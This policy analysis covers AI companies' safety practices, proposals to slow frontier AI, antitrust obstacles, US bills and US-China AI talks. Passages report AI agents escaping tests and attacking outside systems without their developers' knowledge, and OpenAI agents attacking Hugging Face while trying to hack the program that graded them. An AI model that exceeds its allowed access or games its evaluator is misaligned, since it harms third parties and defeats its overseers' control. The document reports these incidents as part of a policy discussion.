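*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relays two explanations from a New York Times investigation for why OpenAI's AI went out of control. Joshua Saxe, an executive at an AI security company, thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about protecting its systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, partly blamed OpenAI for poor security and for careless training that made its models prone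 to such behaviour, but said the other companies were not much better.

Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. All four companies had such incidents, which suggests a common cause. It could be competition or the difficulty of containing capable agents. OpenAI had the most incidents, more than ten, and experts considered some of them the most serious. Its rivals were under similar commercial pressure, so competition does not explain why OpenAI did worse. Management might explain it, but OpenAI may also have found more incidents because it looked harder for them.

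OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took every safety report seriously but needed to improve faster. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was a real sacrifice for a company trying to raise money, but a brief one, since OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

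A dispute over dismissals made it harder to tell how much had changed. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and they feared it would go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied both charges and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but if other employees believe the researchers, they may be slower to raise safety concerns.

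### Restraint that cost money

Companies have sometimes held back models for safety reasons even when doing so was expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write programs to exploit them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. About two months later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

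The delay gave rivals two months to catch up with a product that Anthropic already had. It may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, because the company had more demand than computing capacity and could sell its other models to the customers it turned away. The announcement also advertised the model's power, but the danger was real enough to justify caution. Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting weaknesses, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

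The US government initiated later restrictions. Days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend it, and OpenAI later limited the release of one of its models at the government's request. These cases provide little evidence of how companies behave when the choice is theirs.

Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in early 2026 because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its models, objecting to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use and began to seek defence work. Competition for contracts is one likely reason. Another is that many in the industry came to see military AI as necessary against China. That belief would have changed company policies even without rival bidders.

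In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They are supposed to check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. The work had begun by November. The arrangement costs little revenue directly, but it exposes trade secrets to outsiders who could embarrass the company before a share sale.

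In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, many will apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after Andersen had approved its accounts.

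His objection is strong against an evaluator who must judge Anthropic's safety, but weaker against one who only reports facts, such as when a training run ended, because rivals or a later regulator could catch a false statement. Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement with either kind of evaluator at any time.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders have long argued that a successful, careful company can push its rivals to adopt safer practices as well as limit its own damage. They call this a race to the top. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

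Amodei acknowledges that, under this theory, a company influences its rivals more when it leads the field, but its lead also speeds everyone up. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

He does not name the practices that recruits helped to spread, so the evidence for the theory has to come from public cases. The best is Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI published a similar one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after. Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that followed Anthropic's example. California, New York and the European Union later drew on these policies when they wrote rules requiring developers to publish safety policies.

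But governments were pushing in the same direction at the time. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write frameworks of this kind. Google DeepMind published its own days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic provided the template, but political pressure probably helped persuade other companies to use it.

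Filters against biological weapons are a second possible case. In May 2025 Anthropic began using software that screens questions and answers for help with making chemical or biological weapons. It says some other companies have since adopted similar filters. OpenAI introduced comparable protections two months later, but its policy already required them once a model might help a novice cause such harm. The two companies may have acted alike because their models reached the same level at about the same time, rather than because OpenAI copied Anthropic.

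In its April 2026 policy, Meta imitated its competitors both in strengthening its safety commitments and in weakening them. The company added loss of control to the dangers it would assess and promised to publish a description of how it wanted its models to behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. It also dropped its promise to stop at the critical level of risk.

Loopholes may also spread by imitation. OpenAI added its clause about reckless rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its own escape clause to cover much the same situation. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but the evidence that companies imitate each other's good practices is often just as circumstantial.

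Most of the practices that spread, such as written policies, tests, filters and reports, let a company release its next model on schedule. Companies either did not copy one another's promises to pause, or copied them and later withdrew them. Anthropic's current policy has the same limit: the company will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a release to do it. A race to the top can therefore raise standards for precautions that don't delay releases, but there is little sign that it can slow companies down.

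It also has limited reach. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had no published safety policy by June 2026, although all of them had signed general commitments. Chinese companies recruit mostly from a different pool of engineers, so Anthropic's job candidates have few chances to influence them. That explanation doesn't apply to xAI, which recruits in Silicon Valley. xAI has a safety policy, but the index's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

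### Is Anthropic making the race worse?

On 18 November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

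The signers included both people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up, so the list is a poor guide to what is wrong with Anthropic. The charge itself is easier to assess. Anthropic intends to pursue recursive self-improvement, as its own filing shows, and it also warns about the danger. Doing both would be consistent only if its participation made the whole race safer.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf adds that the rules Amodei proposes would require rivals to do what Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage. This is a reason to look closely at those rules, but a requirement can favour one company and still make everyone safer.

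In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that the danger depends on who builds AI and how they do it. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He believes the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, because the company has invented safety methods that others can use and shown that careful practices are compatible with success.

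Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, but in Gan's model, a third racing company raises the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To offset this, the third company would have to cut the industry's total hazard by about 45% through its inventions and its example, and by more if safer methods led its rivals to speed up. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a few copied policies and filters would not be enough, and that Anthropic's case rests mainly on safety research that others use or on laws that it helps to bring about.

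Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Until February 2026, a published policy named conditions under which the company would have to pause. The decision now depends much more on the judgement of its leaders. According to Anthropic's own list, they have revised the policy three more times since February, all by the end of May.

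## Can competing companies be held to a common pace?

Anthropic's promises bind only Anthropic, so if it slows down, its rivals can use the time to catch up. Amodei therefore wants the whole industry to slow down together. Several rival chief executives have said they agree, but US antitrust law may prevent the companies from arranging a slowdown among themselves.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

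1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, such as METR. Anthropic has promised to do so and asked governments to require it of its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

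The evaluators matter to the other two steps because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have too. Under the plan, companies would keep training new models but spend longer making each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind about how fast AI should advance. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

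Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause for six months and none did. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

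This is a good argument about laboratory research, but his plan also needs trained evaluators, legal permission to coordinate and a regulator. Governments and companies could have started on all of these in 2023, however weak the models were. His reasoning could also justify waiting indefinitely, since each year's models will be more informative than the last.

### The five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei added an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

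1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
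4. A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three principles would make companies more careful at whatever speed they chose, although a government that blocked a training run would also slow that company down. Only the last two address speed directly. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the waiting period would provide only a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants. The fifth principle would have to provide the rest, and it is the hardest to enforce while estimates of the rate of progress remain as uncertain as METR's.

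Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

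Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How Altman, Musk and the White House responded

Altman had already endorsed the idea in August, after a petition by AI company employees. He told reporters at the Capitol that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but that companies needed to pace AI as it grew more capable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). He was also open to mandatory testing before release, but said the "right version matters a lot". After Amodei's September essay, Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.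 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to the blogger Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

None of these remarks included a specific speed, so they didn't commit anyone to anything. But they suggest that the leaders of four competing companies see some advantage in a slowdown that covers them all.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It preferred that the companies promise better safety controls.

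### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Six executives signed it with Trump: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Its commitments have four layers: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from hacking into systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The internal team and the committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

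The first layer covers the kind of failure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed. Under the other three layers, staff warnings should reach people who are not responsible for the release date.

The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. US regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but they would first have to find out that a company had broken its promise.

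The accord also does not address speed, and Gan's model suggests that audits alone leave the incentive to race unchanged. Still, an auditor already working inside a company could later check whether it was complying with a waiting period or a limit on research compute. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

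Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, as Basu reported. How much the accord helps hold companies to a common pace depends on whether legislation follows.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts normally treat an agreement among competitors to limit output the same way.

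If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to release stronger models for six months, the agreement would have the same form as one between mining companies to hold back ore. Customers would have to wait for better models.

The companies would answer that the pause was for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

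The risk depends on the arrangement. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. The table also includes ordinary safety cooperation and a legal mandate.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
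| Companies share safety research or write common standards | Usually low, but less certain if they share unreleased models |
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test holds back another's product |
| Companies agree to pause together | High, because a court might refuse to consider the safety argument |
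| A statute makes every company pause | Very low, because the companies are obeying the law |

The promises, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties that make a pause work also expose companies to antitrust liability, because they help prove that competitors made an agreement.

Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety standards. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that courts should ordinarily judge joint work on standards and safety tests under the rule of reason. It cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already applies that rule to joint research ventures. But the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict what the partners research separately, so it would help companies that studied alignment together but not those that agreed to do less capability research.

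Rivals already cooperate in limited ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. According to Lawfare, they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. In 2026 they and Google began sharing information about Chinese attempts to copy their models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

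### What the government could permit

US agencies could at least make the existing rules clearer. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors and have since asked for comments on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. The head of its antitrust division said in April 2026 that he was open to "creative solutions" but would crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

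Such a letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-raising scheme by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it.

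A statutory exemption would give much better protection, but few people outside the industry support one. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao called the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026).

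Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a company that wants everyone to slow down needs either a law requiring a slowdown or permission to arrange one privately. It may ask for both if it doubts that Congress will act. The better reason to refuse a broad exemption is that companies might use it for agreements unrelated to safety. They would not need an exemption if a law set the pace.

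Companies could also try to slow down without an agreement. Each could announce its own pace and have evaluators publish the facts, while its rivals decided separately whether to follow. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that two companies might keep to a safe pace this way if each could quickly see what the other was doing. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delayed training run could be first steps toward this. But a rival that did not want to slow down could ignore them, and private talks about timing could turn separate decisions into an illegal agreement.

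### Three bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Amodei also recommends leaving those laws in place. The table shows what each proposal would regulate.

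| | Safety practice | Release | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models | No limit |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations | Advanced models would need approval first | No limit |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations, government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | The government could block dangerous models | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

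Only the SAFE AI Act would therefore allow a common pace, and even then the regulator would have to decide to use the power.

Approval before release is a poor substitute for a limit on speed, because a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. A long approval process might even speed that research up, since the company could use the chips it had set aside for serving customers to do capability research while it waited. To prevent this, the government would have to control internal use as well, as Amodei's second principle would allow.

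The SAFE AI Act could also come too late. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect around July 2028. Amodei feared that misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, a period that would end in September 2027.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats say AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer in early December.

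### Would a common pace protect the leader?

Trent writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and Karpf likewise objects that Amodei's plan favours Anthropic. They have a point, because a uniform slowdown preserves the order of the companies and makes the leader's advantage last longer. Suppose one company scores 60 on a capability index, its rival scores 50, and each gains two points a month. The rival is five months behind. If a rule cuts both to one point a month, the gap is still ten points, but the rival is now ten months behind.

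Under a rule that applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leader would gain one point a month while its rival continued to gain two, and after ten months both would score 70. The industry's best AI would have advanced no faster than under the uniform rule, but the leader would have lost its lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait also covers only models that advance the frontier.

The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the frontier rather than each company's growth. Companies in the lead may well resist such a rule, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. The regulator would also need a reliable way to tell which company was ahead, but the rankings in late 2026 depended on the test.

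Mowshowitz objects that a race to the top is still a race. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks racing for the lead isn't worthwhile, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can also influence its rivals from second place.

### Should the industry police itself?

Karpf accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself, and cites another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR is not truly independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Karpf also cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who argues that the agency could do much more with its existing powers to hold companies liable for harm.

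The description fits the White House Accord better than it fits Amodei's plan. In September he had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argued that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

Gyges's criticism still matters because a law could require evaluators but let each company choose and pay its own. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by using government evaluators, whom a company could not dismiss. The evaluators would need enough expertise to understand the work, and Karpf's worry about pay would apply to them too. Stronger FTC enforcement would help with ordinary harms, but a fine after a catastrophe would come too late.

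### Would a domestic rule help foreign rivals?

An American law would not slow companies in China, so Amodei wants to slow them by other means. He wants the United States to block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills for these purposes: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

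These measures would let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead, but the government has not applied them consistently. For example, it approved sales of H200 chips to China. Anyone who opposes a slowdown because of China should be at least as worried about those sales.

The Toda Peace Institute raised a different objection in response to an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that rules for dangers on this scale must cover more than a group of democracies. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next big advance, and it wants an international body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Setting these up would take far longer than passing an American law, and when Trump announced the accord he was rejecting calls even to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

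Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, which is about as long as the American lead over China that Alexander estimated in 2025. If both figures are right, the slowdown Amodei wants could use up the whole lead, and a longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

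## What have the United States and China agreed while competing, and could limits be checked?

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither government has announced a limit on how capable AI may become. If they ever negotiate one, each will want verification, a way to check that the other is complying.

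### Three summits in one year

The two countries already had one modest agreement. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden stated that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) points out that even this uncontroversial statement was not easy to obtain. Chinese officials tend to be sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

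Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales and Chinese help with rare earth shortages, but nothing about AI. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had also agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

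Officials held the first of these talks in September, just before Xi came to Washington. It was the first official dialogue on AI with China under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two sides met as part of their trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

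During his state visit from 23 to 25 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The visit produced a permanent dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, immediately wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Days later, while announcing the accord with American AI companies, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

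The remark did not end the dialogue. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance it and that one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

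It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November, as the two governments had planned. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions a separate session or describes any testing methods the two sides had shared. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua and Bessent did not mention one. The article also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump uses the word for all AI, so this doesn't show that they discussed AI that far exceeds human abilities.

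### What did both sides put in writing?

Each government published its own account of the summits, and the accounts often differ.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the list of results | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November; an incident channel; a shared name for the technology | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November; an incident channel |
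| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions; no autonomous AI for major military actions | More communication on security risks; AI always under human control |

The September lists are the closest thing to an agreed text, because their passages on the dialogue and the channel are almost identical. The White House reported that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout, so China's list does not reflect any agreement the leaders may have made on the name.

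The main evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's account. Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it, though the broader phrase about human control is compatible with it. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would cover a single drone strike, but then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow smaller ones to begin without one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

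Xi's phrase could go much further if taken literally, because it would require a government to stop its companies from building an AI that far exceeds the best humans and that nobody can control. But a government that expected its own superintelligence to obey could repeat the phrase and build it anyway. The phrase would become a limit only if the two sides agreed on a test of control and on what to do when a system failed it.

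The incident channel is more concrete, though the governments have published few details. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the White House's account. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has said what kind of notice each side would give the other.

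If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick warning could prevent that, but only if the American company notices the escape and promptly tells its government, and Beijing believes the warning. The company may not notice, since several companies' models attacked outside systems in 2026 without the companies' knowledge. A state could also use such a warning to disguise a real attack as an accident.

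Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modelling a permanent dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from attending. Tying the AI talks to summits and trade negotiations puts regular meetings at risk, since a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks too.

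Each government would also have to decide who speaks for it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or talking with other countries about risk. China has a similar problem, with responsibility divided among ministries, security services and the armed forces. The Treasury has led for the United States so far, but it is better suited to trade talks than to discussing how to test a model for deception.

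### Did the chip rules help or hurt the talks?

The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips even as this diplomacy continued. The Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. If Moonshot AI lost this access entirely, it would need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources quoted in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

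China had proposed its own export controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to run a restricted model on machines abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology already public would be exempt, and companies releasing open-weight models would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

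These measures did not stop the talks. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and the two spoke of building on their progress (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Analysts expected the chip rule to test the relationship in the following months (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). A trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

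Rivalry kept the talks small. After the September summit, Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI's value for global competition, which makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

American officials could argue that the chip controls brought China into talks. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that China was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls.

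However, a threat is most useful in a negotiation if the other side can remove it by making a concession. The Commerce Department imposed its rule before the leaders met, and Bessent did not report any Chinese concession on AI in exchange for easing it. He also said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The rule therefore looks more like part of the race than part of a bargain. China's controls are somewhat more plausible as a bargaining chip because Beijing can still soften the draft, though there is no public evidence that it has offered to.

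Chip controls also have mixed effects on any future limit. They slow Chinese companies, and licences give Washington a record of who is using the restricted chips. But the controls encourage China to make its own chips, which are harder for outsiders to count. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, as it tried to develop domestic ones.

### China's fear of containment

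In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted safety talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless. Washington did tighten them four months later. The wider fear is that safety talks are a form of containment, in which the United States cites the dangers of AI to hold China back while its own companies stay ahead.

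Bessent's remarks partly support it. In May he said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world". In November he said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei's plan for a slowdown likewise depends on denying China chips while American companies take longer over safety. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get in return.

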